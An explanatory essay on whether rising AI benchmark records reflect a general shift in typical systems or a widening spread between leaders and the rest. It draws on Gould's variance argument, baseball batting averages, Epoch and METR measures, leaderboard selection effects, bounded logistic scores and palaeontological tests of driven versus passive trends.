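# Does progress on AI benchmarks reflect a shift in typical systems or a widening spread?

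## Two ways the best score can rise

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a system's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Researchers use benchmarks to track AI progress, and the highest score to date tends to get the most attention. That score can rise because AI systems in general have improved, which is a shift, or because the best systems have improved while typical ones have hardly changed, which is a widening spread. A chart of record scores can look the same in both cases.

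Suppose five systems score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 out of 100. A year later they might score 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, or they might score 10, 15, 30, 50 and 70.

| | Scores | Median | Mean | Best | Best minus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| After a shift | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| After a widening spread | 10, 15, 30, 50, 70 | 30 | 35 | 70 | 40 |

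The best score rises from 50 to 70 in both cases. The median, the score of the middle system, ends at 50 after the shift but stays at 30 after the spread, where one of the weaker systems even scores lower than before. The mean also rises by 5 points in the spread because the two leaders pull it up, so the median represents the typical system better.

A small identity separates the two movements:

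change in the maximum = change in the median + change in the gap between them

For the shift, the identity gives 20 = 20 + 0, and for the spread, 20 = 0 + 20. Most real data will fall between these two cases. If the median had risen to 42, the sum would be 20 = 12 + 8, and we could attribute 60% of the best score's rise to the shift. The identity holds for any list of numbers, so it doesn't show what caused the change. It also applies when the best score falls, or stays the same while the median moves.

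### Gould's left wall and the .400 hitter

The classic treatment of this problem is Stephen Jay Gould's 1988 presidential address to the Paleontological Society, *Trends as changes in variance*. Gould argued that palaeontologists had misread many trends in the history of life as movement up or down, when the variety among species had actually grown or shrunk. He thought they made this mistake because they watched extreme values, which may be only the tail of a distribution, or averages, which drift as species appear and die out. One of his examples was Cope's rule, the old generalisation that animal lineages tend to get bigger. Planktonic foraminifers, tiny shelled organisms of the open sea, had followed the rule three separate times, and Gould attributed all three to a growing number of species descended from small founders.

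Gould's popular book *Full House* (1996) has two main cases, the history of life and a puzzle from baseball. His 1994 magazine article *The Evolution of Life on the Earth* gives the version of the biological case that is easiest to follow. It starts from what he calls the left wall, the simplest form of life that chemistry and physics allow. Life began right beside this wall, and lineages can become either simpler or more complex. Those that become simpler move into space that simple organisms already occupy, so the range of life stays the same. Occasionally a lineage becomes more complex than anything before it, which extends the range to the right. Bacteria have grown in number and are still the mode, the most common form of life, as they were 3.5 billion years ago.

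Gould also pointed out that the animals in the familiar sequence from jellyfish through trilobite and fish to human being are distant relatives, not a line of descent. They are successive record holders, so an arrow drawn through them connects the extremes of a whole system. A line through record-setting AI models can have the same problem, since the next record often comes from a different developer.

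This process need not favour complexity. Shermer (1996), reviewing the book, quotes Gould's description of it as "random motion away from simple beginnings", and the usual picture is a drunkard's walk. *The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity*, an essay by a critic, describes organisms in Gould's account as merely wandering into complexity. For example, sixteen walkers start at a wall and each takes four steps, tossing a coin before each one to decide whether to move away from the wall or towards it. A walker who is at the wall and should step towards it stays put. On average, six walkers finish at the wall, four finish one step out, four finish two steps out, one finishes three steps out and one finishes four steps out. The leader is four steps out although no walker had any tendency to go forward, and the most common position is still the wall.

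The median walker, though, has moved out by one step, so the identity gives 4 = 1 + 3. A wall alone therefore raises the median a little, and Gould's claim about bacteria, which concerns the mode, does not automatically apply to the median. Biologists call this kind of rise a passive trend. *Evolutionary Trends*, an article in the journal *Evolution: Education and Outreach*, illustrates it with body sizes that start near a lower limit and can only spread upwards. In a driven trend, by contrast, most lineages tend to increase. Biologists have devised tests to tell the two apart.

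Gould's critics accepted that the extreme had moved but disagreed with him about why. Robert Wright, who had harshly reviewed an earlier book of Gould's, observed in Beliefnet (2002) that *Full House* allows for growth in the complexity of the most complex species. The reason is clearer with AI, since developers are plainly trying to improve their systems rather than changing them at random. But a few developers with a great deal of money and a clear aim could still widen the spread, just as blind chance could, without improving the typical system.

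Baseball shows the reverse case, in which the best score has fallen. A player's batting average is his hits divided by his official times at bat. An average of .300 is excellent, and fewer than one player in ten reaches it in a given year. Seven players reached .400 between 1900 and 1930, but nobody has done so since 1941. A natural explanation is that hitters have got worse, or that pitchers and fielders have improved more than hitters have.

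In *Losing the Edge* (1983), Gould tried another explanation. He took the five highest and five lowest batting averages among regular players in each league and year, and measured how far each group was from the league average. In the nineteenth century, the best hitters were 91 points above it (a point is one thousandth). The gap fell to 81 points in 1901–30 and 69 over the next five decades. The worst hitters' gap also shrank, from 71 points below the league average to the mid-30s, though it returned to the 40s in the 1970s, after the leagues had added teams and many weaker players had become regulars. The league average barely changed between the periods that matter most for the puzzle. In the American League, it was .259 in 1911–20 and .257 in 1951–60. With a steady league average, narrowing the gap from 81 points to 69 lowers the best averages by 12 points without anyone hitting worse.

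The effect on rare feats is much larger than one might expect from 12 points. Dan Fox, in Baseball Prospectus' *The Myth of the Golden Age*, extended Gould's series to 2006 and found that the spread had kept shrinking. An average of .400 was 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the 1920s and 3.98 above it in the 1990s. If batting averages followed a normal curve, about one regular player in 290 would have hit at least .400 in the 1920s, and about one in 29,000 in the 1990s.

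A batting average is the outcome of a contest between hitters and pitchers, so the league average can stay at .260 while both improve. Batting averages alone therefore cannot prove Gould's stronger claim that play got better. He also drew on other evidence, such as the rise in fielding averages, which have a maximum of 1.000, and the progress of athletic records in other sports. In a passage quoted by the Star Tribune (1996), he pictures the average player moving closer to a "right wall" of human ability while the gap between the ordinary and the best shrinks. Fox also describes a more direct method, in which Nate Silver compared players who stayed in a league from one season to the next and chained the comparisons together. Measured against the American League of 1975, the level of play rose from 0.846 in the American League of 1927 to 1.167 in the National League of 2005. These comparisons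 can be skewed because players age and because those who keep their places have often had a lucky year. The analyst Tom Tango corrected for both and concluded that improvement had slowed, particularly in the last 30 to 40 years. AI benchmarks are simpler in this respect because the questions on a fixed test do not get harder as systems improve, so improvement in the typical system raises the median score.

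A record can also stand still while nearly everybody gets better. Michael Shermer, who rode in and helped run a 3,000-mile bicycle race across the United States, reports in *Evolution Up Against a Wall* that the winning time fell from 12 days and 3 hours to 7 days and 23 hours in the race's first decade. The record did not change over the next five years, yet half of the riders routinely beat earlier records. The left side of the identity is zero here because the gain in the middle and the shrinking gap cancel out, so anyone who followed only the record would have missed the improvement.

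### How AI researchers measure the best and the rest

A benchmark's floor is the lowest score a system can be expected to get, such as 25% for pure guessing on four-option questions, and its ceiling is the highest, usually 100%. The frontier is the best performance available at a given date. Which model is at the frontier can depend on the measure. In November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index and trailed it by three points on another.

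They tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks, 41 according to its *Overview*, into a single capability score per model. A combined index is needed because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and then no longer separate the best systems from the merely good. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to infer each benchmark's difficulty from models tested on several of them, which allows short series to be joined into a long one. The scale has no maximum. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that a step of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it.

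The other common measure is the 50% time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. This figure describes how difficult the tasks are, and o3 may complete them much faster than people do.

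Time horizons also show a weakness of the identity. Its split between shift and spread depends on the scale. Suppose the best horizon goes from 8 minutes to 64 while the median goes from 1 minute to 8. In minutes, the identity gives 56 = 7 + 49, which attributes 49 of the 56 minutes to spread. But both horizons have doubled three times, and measured in doublings the rise is all shift. Both answers are correct, so a claim about the gap should include the scale.

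Both measures cover a selected group of models. Epoch aims for wide coverage but concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier, and it requires at least four benchmark results for each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is limited to frontier models, and METR says that its capacity is limited and that it skips some releases. The median of either list is therefore the median of a group made up mostly of leading models.

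### Which system is the typical one

"Typical system" has at least four reasonable meanings, and the answer to the question of shift or spread can differ between them.

One candidate is the median release, the middle model among all those released in some period. It shows whether developers at large keep up with the leaders. If they do, a forecaster can expect new abilities at the frontier to reach most new models after a delay. If they fall behind, the record depends on a handful of companies, and forecasting the best systems becomes in large part forecasting what those companies will spend and decide. However, this median moves when the mix of releases changes. If four small new models that score 20 each are added to the toy example after the shift, where scores run from 30 to 70, the median of the nine is 30 again. The identity now gives 20 = 0 + 20, a pure spread, although every one of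 the original five systems gained 20 points. Any measure that counts releases is open to this composition effect.

Comparing models of similar size or cost avoids much of the problem. The typical system is then the median among models with a similar number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or among models that cost about the same to train or run. If that median rises as fast as the best score, better methods explain most of the progress, and the best systems should continue to improve somewhat even if budgets stop growing. If the median at fixed cost stays flat while the best score rises, that would suggest the leaders are improving by spending more on bigger models. Forecasts of the best score would then depend on forecasts of spending, and people with small budgets could expect little improvement in the models they can afford.

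A customer might care more about the cheaper model that a developer sells for everyday work alongside its flagship. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano together with GPT-5 in August 2025. In Epoch's data they score 142.0 and 138.8 on the ECI against 150 for GPT-5, gaps of 8 and about 11 points. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which would make the differences roughly threefold and nearly fivefold in task length. Gaps on a single date don't show a trend, which requires comparing several generations. If the gap stays the same, today's flagship performance will reach the cheaper model after a fairly steady wait, and if it widens, the wait will get longer. Developers also don't always aim for the record with a new model. In one week of November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings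 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, and Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks priced at $0.10 per million input tokens.

The model that most people use matters most for forecasts of how AI will affect work or schooling. Even people who follow the field closely may not use the best model. In December 2026 Zvi, in *AI #197*, called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and wrote in the same passage that he was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, because Astra had become less useful in many ways. His habits are only an example, not evidence about the public. A company can give the typical user a better model overnight by changing the default in a popular product, even if no model sets a new record. A record-setting model that few people can afford or get access to doesn't change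 what the typical user has.

For the best systems, the distinction may make little difference in the short run. If each toy future repeats its changes for another year, the record rises from 70 to 90 in both, provided that the leader in the spread gains another 20 points. Forecasters usually draw a line through the records, which correctly predicts 90 in both cases. But the median for all systems is 70 after the shift and 30 after the spread, so a forecaster who assumed that the median follows the record at a constant distance would overestimate it by 40 points in the second case.

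## What chance and bounded scales do to the best score

The best score can rise even when no system has improved, because more systems have taken the test. Suppose the scores of new models follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 models will then score about 65 on average (1.54 standard deviations above the mean), the best of 100 about 75 (2.51), and the best of 1,000 about 82 (3.24).

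The highest of N independent scores is below a given level only if all N are. If each score has probability F of being below that level, the probability that all of them are is F^N. For example, if 70 is two standard deviations above the mean, a single model has a 97.7% chance of scoring below it, but the chance that 100 models all do is only about 10%. Each tenfold increase in the number of models raises the expected highest score by less. Going from 10 models to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.73.

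The median stays near 50 throughout. Splitting the record's rise into a change in the median and a change in the gap between best and median would therefore attribute all of it to spread, even though the distribution has not widened. That gap is a fair measure of spread only when the number of models is similar at both dates. The distance from the median to the 0.9 quantile, the score that 90% of systems fall below, is a safer measure because in a normal distribution it is about 1.28 standard deviations however many models there are.

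### Publishing the best of several versions

Developers can obtain many scores privately before the public sees one. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots, visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into an Arena Score using the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a chatbot's strength from its wins, its losses and the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the site also let a few developers test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. They sampled contests on the site from January to March 2025 and worked out who had made the private models. Meta had 27 in the period before it released Llama 4, Google had 10 and academic laboratories had none.

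To test how such a choice affects a score, the researchers created versions whose true strength averaged 1200, simulated votes on them and recorded the best score for up to 50 versions. The best score rose with the number of versions. The size of the effect is less clear. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, but more versions cannot give a smaller gain under the same conditions.

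In March 2025 they also tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The identical copies' scores can differ only by luck, and their margins of error were about 20 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and publishing the better of two copies would add about 6 points on average. Publishing the best of 27 would add about 22. Either gain would disappear if the winner were tested again. When the versions really differ, as Meta's presumably did, part of the gain would remain on a retest, but the developer's average version is no better than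 before.

Choosing the best version can also help explain why records sometimes fall so quickly. Google took first place on the Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it the next day with another experimental version of Gemini. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that a company could regain first place so soon without testing several versions at once. Their evidence is circumstantial because they did not observe private tests from that period.

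A constant amount of selection does not produce a lasting upward trend. If every developer always publishes the best of 27 versions, all the scores are too high by a similar amount and the slope of the record hardly changes. Selection would keep raising the record only if the number of versions kept multiplying. It has more effect on the gap between developers who can choose among versions and those who cannot. In another simulation by the same researchers, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only its developer could pick from several versions.

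Access to the site's data can also widen the measured gap. The researchers estimate that 61.4% of the data went to developers of proprietary models. When they trained a model on a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits on other tasks were limited. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the Arena, and the paper discloses this interest.

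### Nineteen records where chance predicts five

Counting records is a simple way to test whether anything has changed at all. If scores are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the latest of k models is equally likely to hold any rank from first to last. Its chance of being the best so far is 1/k, so the expected number of records among N models is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N

This result holds for any distribution, normal or not, as long as ties are negligible. The sum grows slowly, from 2.9 for 10 models to 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. Whether one model sets a record is independent of whether the earlier ones did, so the variance of the number of records is the sum of (1/k)(1 − 1/k).

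Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, as of 1 September 2026, lists 230 models released since February 2023. For that many models, the formula predicts 6.0 records by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.1. But developers often release several models on the same day, and the table does not show which came first, so it is safer to count each release date once and use its best score. This gives 169 dates and 19 records. The first is LLaMA-65B in February 2023, which counts as a record because it comes first, and the latest is Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Chance would give about 4.9 records over 169 dates, and the probability of 19 or more is below one in a million.

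Epoch itself marks 23 models in the table as state of the art. It keeps separate lists for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Five models on the list of other models did not beat the best reasoning model of their time. Removing those five and adding LLaMA-65B, which is on neither list, gives the figure of 19.

Some of the 19 records were set by small margins. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.32 points, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.29, while the 90% intervals on these scores can be several points wide. Four records improved on the previous best by less than a point. Excluding them leaves 15, still three times as many as expected by chance. Epoch favors models that might reach the frontier, which should also raise the count above what a list of all releases would give.

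The test rejects an unchanged distribution but not a widening one, because both a widening spread and a steady shift can produce many records. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each release scores above or below a fixed middle, and the distance from that middle grows by one point with each release. Every model that scores above the middle then sets a record, so 230 releases would produce about 115 records. If each model instead scored one point higher than the last, all 230 would set records.

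Independence is also a strong assumption, because developers build new models on what they learned from earlier ones. Suppose instead that each score equals the previous one plus a random step, equally likely to go up or down. Over 169 releases, such a sequence would set about 15 records on average, with a standard deviation of about 11, so 19 records would be unremarkable. The real table mixes many developers and is not a single sequence like this, but the calculation shows that the test rules out less than its tiny probability suggests.

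The growing number of models can explain at most about a fifth of the rise in the best score, by a rough estimate from the same table. The rest must come from some real change in the models. The table's 50 models from 2023 have a standard deviation of about 14 ECI points. Going from 50 draws to 230 raises the expected maximum of a normal distribution by about 0.54 standard deviations, or 7 to 8 points, while the actual record rose by 36 points, from 126 to 162. The normal distribution probably exaggerates the effect of extra draws, because the 2023 scores have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top.

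### How an even improvement can look uneven

A test with a lowest and a highest possible score distorts the spread even when luck plays no part. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models a score with this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's latent ability, an estimated quantity with no upper or lower limit, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α controls how sharply the score rises with ability, and it is lower when the tasks vary more in difficulty.

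In a hypothetical example, three systems with abilities of −1, 0 and 1 take a benchmark with α = 1 and D = 3. Each system then gains three units of ability, and later three more.

| | Abilities | Scores | Best minus median | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1, 0, 1 | 2%, 5%, 12% | 7 points | 10 points |
| After three units | 2, 3, 4 | 27%, 50%, 73% | 23 points | 46 points |
| After six units | 5, 6, 7 | 88%, 95%, 98% | 3 points | 10 points |

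The systems' abilities shift together and stay exactly one unit apart, but their scores first spread out and then bunch together. In the first step, the best score rises by 61 points. The median rises by 45 and the gap between the best score and the median grows by 16, so about a quarter of the progress seems to be widening. In the second step, the best score rises by 25 points, because the median rises by 45 and the gap shrinks by 20.

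The curve relating ability to score is steepest in the middle. At a score of s, its slope is α × s × (1 − s). When α = 1, the slope is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.048 at 5% or 95%, so the same small difference in ability produces a score gap about five times as large at 50% as at either of those scores.

Bounded scores can also hide real changes. On the same benchmark, a leader whose ability rises from 7 to 11 gains less than two percentage points, so a widening at the top would barely show. Near the bottom of the scale, a typical system whose ability rises from −3 to −1 goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, while a leader that gains the same two units, from 2 to 4, goes from 27% to 73%. A hard new benchmark can therefore make it look as if only the leaders are improving.

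The range of scores also depends on the benchmark. With a slope of 2 instead of 1, the middle row of the table would be 12%, 50% and 88%, a range of 76 points for the same systems. A floor above zero, as on multiple-choice tests, compresses differences at the bottom of the scale even more. So one cannot directly compare the range of scores on an old benchmark with the range on a newer one.

A partial remedy is to convert each score into log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), which undoes the logistic curve. Scores of 5%, 50% and 95% become about −2.9, 0 and 2.9, which are equal steps. The conversion works badly near 0% and 100%, where small errors have large effects. Going from 97% to 99% adds 1.1 to the log-odds, while going from 49% to 51% adds 0.08. A score of zero has no finite log-odds.

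The equation is also only an approximation. Across benchmarks with more than 25 scores in the *Rosetta Stone* data, its predictions had an average R² of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A developer that concentrates on code can therefore set a record on a coding benchmark without having the most capable model overall.

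### Do scores really bunch together?

If scores follow a logistic curve, the leaders' scores should draw together as they approach the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest level that seems achievable. For each benchmark, they divided the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected error of that difference to get R. They then calculated an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the top five models are hard to tell apart.

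The index was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. The share at or above 0.7 was 42.9% for benchmarks released within the past 24 months and 54.5% for those older than 60 months. In a regression on several properties at once, a benchmark's age and its number of questions had the most consistent effects. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only eight benchmarks did so.

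The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the index treats uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to keep a few enormous test sets from dominating. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. With the square root, which is about 32, the index is 0.79, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. With the full 1,000, the index is about 0.0006, and the models are easy to tell apart. When the researchers tried the full number, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore safer to rely on than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

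The study's results match the last row of the worked example but can't confirm the whole pattern, because the study compares benchmarks of different ages at one time instead of following each one from hard to easy. It also covers only the top five models, so it can't show whether the typical system is catching up with them or falling behind. The index can also be high when the leaders are all doing badly, which the researchers call stagnation. Scores in the worked example are likewise as close together at the start as at the end.

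*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) defines a benchmark's power to discriminate at a given date as the standard deviation of scores among models released around that date. This measure comes closer to the question than a gap among the top five because it can include weaker models. But even if all models improve equally, the standard deviation will rise and then fall as they move up the logistic curve. A fairer comparison would use dates when the median model was at about the same point on the curve, such as near 50% on an older benchmark and near 50% on its replacement. The two benchmarks would also need similar slopes.

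Krakauer's data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. He fitted three kinds of curve to the running maximum, the highest score reached up to each date, on five of the benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 92% fitted far better than a straight line. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the S-shaped curve fitted only slightly better. A straight line fitted best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, which is an impossible score. Each fit used only 7 to 10 points, so the evidence for an S shape in the running maximum is strong on only one of the five benchmarks. Even a perfect S shape there would not show how the median score changed.

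Krakauer mainly examines whether a single general factor explains how models score on different benchmarks. This matters for the logistic equation because it represents each model's ability with only one number. Across five benchmarks and 19 models, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. A separate comparison used four benchmarks and grouped models by period. The figure fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards. He interprets the fall as growing specialisation.

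That may be right, but the later figure comes from only four models. Saturation could also explain some of the fall, because a benchmark can't correlate much with others once all the models score nearly the same on it. General progress over time has the opposite effect on the 90% figure. As Krakauer notes, early models do badly on everything and later ones do well, which makes the common factor look stronger. One number per model seems a fair summary of progress over several years, but a less certain way to compare leading models released within a few months of each other.

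The rules for listing results on a leaderboard can also change the spread of scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which reports results on a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can adapt to unfamiliar interactive environments, includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. This could exclude the most expensive attempts, which may be among the best, and so lower the record and narrow the spread. When a model fails to produce a complete set of answers, the remaining tasks count as wrong, which pushes its score towards the bottom of the scale.

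The leaderboard can also list the same model several times, at different levels of reasoning. The median of the entries can then differ from the median of the models, and it can change when a developer submits more settings. The results also come from two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the test. One passes on notes that the model chose to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. A fair test of the logistic pattern would use one harness and one setting per model, and follow all the models as their scores moved up the scale.

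### Can two gaps in ability be equal?

The worked example assumes that systems that start one unit apart are still equally far apart after each gains six units. A sceptic can object that ability has no natural unit, so whether this holds depends on the choice of scale.

Some of the arbitrariness is harmless. The *Rosetta Stone* equation fits equally well if one adds the same number to every ability and difficulty, or multiplies them all by a constant and divides the slopes by it. *Rosetta Stone* therefore fixes the scale by giving one of its benchmarks, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Adding a number leaves every gap unchanged, and multiplying changes all gaps in the same proportion, so neither can turn a steady gap into a growing one. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit likewise cannot turn steady warming into accelerating warming.

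Stretching one part of the scale more than another, however, can turn a pure shift into a widening. Let A = e^C be a new measure of ability and B = e^D a new measure of difficulty. When α = 1, the equation becomes score = A/(A + B), which predicts the same scores. The three systems now begin at 0.37, 1 and 2.7, go to 7.4, 20 and 55, and end at 148, 403 and 1,097. The gap between the best and the median grows from 1.7 to 35 and then to 693. Because both versions predict the same scores, no benchmark result can show which is right.

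The new scale isn't artificial either, since it has the same form as strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning. The logistic curve is also a choice. *Rosetta Stone* uses it to keep the framework as simple as possible, but another S-shaped curve could fit many of the same scores and place very strong and very weak systems at different distances from the middle.

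Defenders of the original scale can point out that the best models' estimated abilities rose roughly in a straight line over time, although the equation used to estimate them contains no dates. The estimates also closely tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. These patterns make the scale convenient for forecasting, but they don't establish that equal steps on it are equal amounts of ability, because time horizons can be compared in minutes or in doublings. An employer who pays by the hour may reasonably regard the gap between 10 and 30 hours as much larger than the gap between 10 and 30 minutes, although both are a tripling.

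The objection affects claims about the size of a gap but not claims about order. In the worked example, even the weakest system after the first step is better than the best system was at the start, whether measured in raw scores (27% against 12%), the original units of ability (2 against 1) or the stretched ones (7.4 against 2.7). If the median had stayed the same while the leader pulled away, all three scales would show an unchanged median.

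Another way to measure the gap is to count the months until the typical system reaches the best system's current level, which requires no unit of ability. If the ECI record keeps rising by about 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate for reasoning models, a system 7 points behind the record is about six months behind. This lag depends on how fast the record rises, so if the record speeds up, typical systems can stay six months behind while the gap in points keeps growing.

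## Tests from palaeontology for telling a shift from a spread

Palaeontologists face the same ambiguity with fossils, and ask whether a trend is driven or passive. The biologist Daniel McShea defined these terms precisely in 1994. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, the forces acting on lineages (lines of ancestors and descendants) mostly point the same way in a driven trend and in different directions in a passive one. A driven trend toward larger size gives forecasters a reason to expect the next descendant to be larger, whereas in a passive trend, a species well above the lower size limit is about as likely to have smaller descendants as larger ones.

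"Driven" and "passive" describe a mechanism, while "shift" and "widening spread" describe a pattern, and a driven trend can produce either pattern. If five lineages start at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and each gains 20 points, the trend is driven and the pattern is a shift. If they instead gain 1, 1, 2, 10 and 20 points, the trend is still driven, because every lineage rises. But the median rises only from 30 to 32 while the best rises from 50 to 70, so nearly all of the change is spread.

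The median can also rise even if no lineage changes. If the lineages at 10 and 20 die out and the one at 50 splits into three, the list becomes 30, 40, 50, 50 and 50, and the median goes from 30 to 50. Jablonski (2017) points out in *Approaches to Macroevolution* that McShea's driven trends exclude such sorting by survival and branching, although the broader term "active trend" includes it.

The answer can also differ between a group and the lineages within it. A diagram in *Evolutionary Trends*, based on later work by McShea, shows a large group whose minimum rises, as in a driven trend, although each lineage only spreads upwards from its own fixed lower limit. For this to happen, new lineages must start higher than old ones, and the old ones must disappear. The diagram also shows the reverse case, in which some lineages move steadily up and others steadily down, but the group as a whole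 only spreads out above its lower limit.

### Does the minimum rise?

The simplest test is to check whether the smallest values in the distribution rise. McShea illustrated it with two simulations, which *Evolutionary Trends* reproduces. The average rose in both. In the passive simulation, the smallest values stayed at or near the lower limit while the largest grew. In the driven one, the smallest values rose as well.

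The minimum can rise without a driven trend if small-bodied groups happen to die out and the groups that replace them happen to be larger. According to *Evolutionary Trends*, only comparisons between ancestors and their descendants can distinguish this case from steady growth within lineages.

A flat minimum does not prove a passive trend either, because the minimum, like the maximum, depends on the number of species. Suppose sizes follow a normal distribution, and the whole distribution moves up by one standard deviation while the number of species grows from 10 to 100. The expected minimum barely changes, going from 1.54 to 1.51 standard deviations below the old average, because the extra species lower it by almost as much as the shift raises it. Missing fossils can also make the minimum seem to rise, if collectors overlook the smallest species only in young rocks, or seem to fall, if they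 overlook them only in old rocks.

In 1997 David Jablonski measured how the sizes of the largest and smallest species changed over about 16 million years in each of 81 genera of bivalves (clams and their relatives) and 110 genera of gastropods (snails and their relatives) from the Late Cretaceous. If species generally evolved to be larger, both sizes should usually have increased. According to Hooper Museum's *Upper limb of an Expanding Size Range?*, both increased in 27–30% of the genera and both decreased in about 26%. In another 25–28%, the largest species got larger and the smallest got smaller. The redrawn data in Jablonski's later article show that the range narrowed in only 9–10%.

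These figures understate the widening because they include genera with a single species at both dates, whose range can shift but not widen. When Jablonski left these genera out, the range had widened in 39% of the bivalve genera and 40% of the gastropod genera, while growth and shrinkage remained about equally common.

The result is good evidence against a general tendency towards larger size in these molluscs. It is weaker evidence that species became more varied in size, because a genus that gains species will usually span a wider range of sizes by chance alone. Comparing genera with similar numbers of species at both dates would avoid this problem.

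### Do descendants exceed their ancestors?

A more direct test compares each species with its ancestor. If change has no direction, about half of the descendants should be larger. However, the ancestor must not be too close to the lower limit. *Evolutionary Trends* gives the example of a distant and very simple ancestor. Its descendants will probably be more complex whether the trend is driven or passive, because they had little room to become simpler.

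Alroy (1998), in *Cope's rule and the dynamics of body mass evolution*, applied this test to North American mammals. He estimated the body mass of 1,534 fossil species from the size of a lower molar. Nobody knows the true ancestor of most fossil species, so he used an older species of the same genus as a stand-in. If several older species were still alive when the new one appeared, he picked one at random, and if none was, he took the last to have died out. This gave him 779 pairs of older and newer species.

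The younger species was larger in 442 pairs, or 56.7%. With no tendency either way, one would expect about 390, with a standard deviation of 14, so the excess is nearly four standard deviations. The average increase was 9.1%, and the two species in a pair appeared an average of only 2.62 million years apart. This growth within genera is equivalent to 0.033 natural-log units per million years. The average mammal overall grew by 0.039, and Alroy found no significant difference between the two rates. Growth within lineages could therefore account for most of the trend.

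However, the smallest mammals stayed about as small as ever, so a test of the minimum alone would have pointed to a passive trend. Alroy compared the change in each pair with the mass of the older species and found almost no tendency to grow among small mammals, which may be why that test would have missed the growth. The tendency was strongest at about 75 kg, where his fitted curve predicts an increase of about 26% from one species to the next. The curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line, so its exact peak is uncertain, but larger mammals did show larger proportional increases. This is a driven trend that also widens the spread.

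The biggest single jump in size had another cause. In the last million years before the extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, 29 measured mammal species averaged 150 g. In the first million years after it, 33 species averaged 1.01 kg, and 27 of them were new. The usual tendency toward larger size was far too weak to produce a nearly sevenfold increase so quickly. Alroy thinks the disappearance of large land animals may have made room for bigger mammals.

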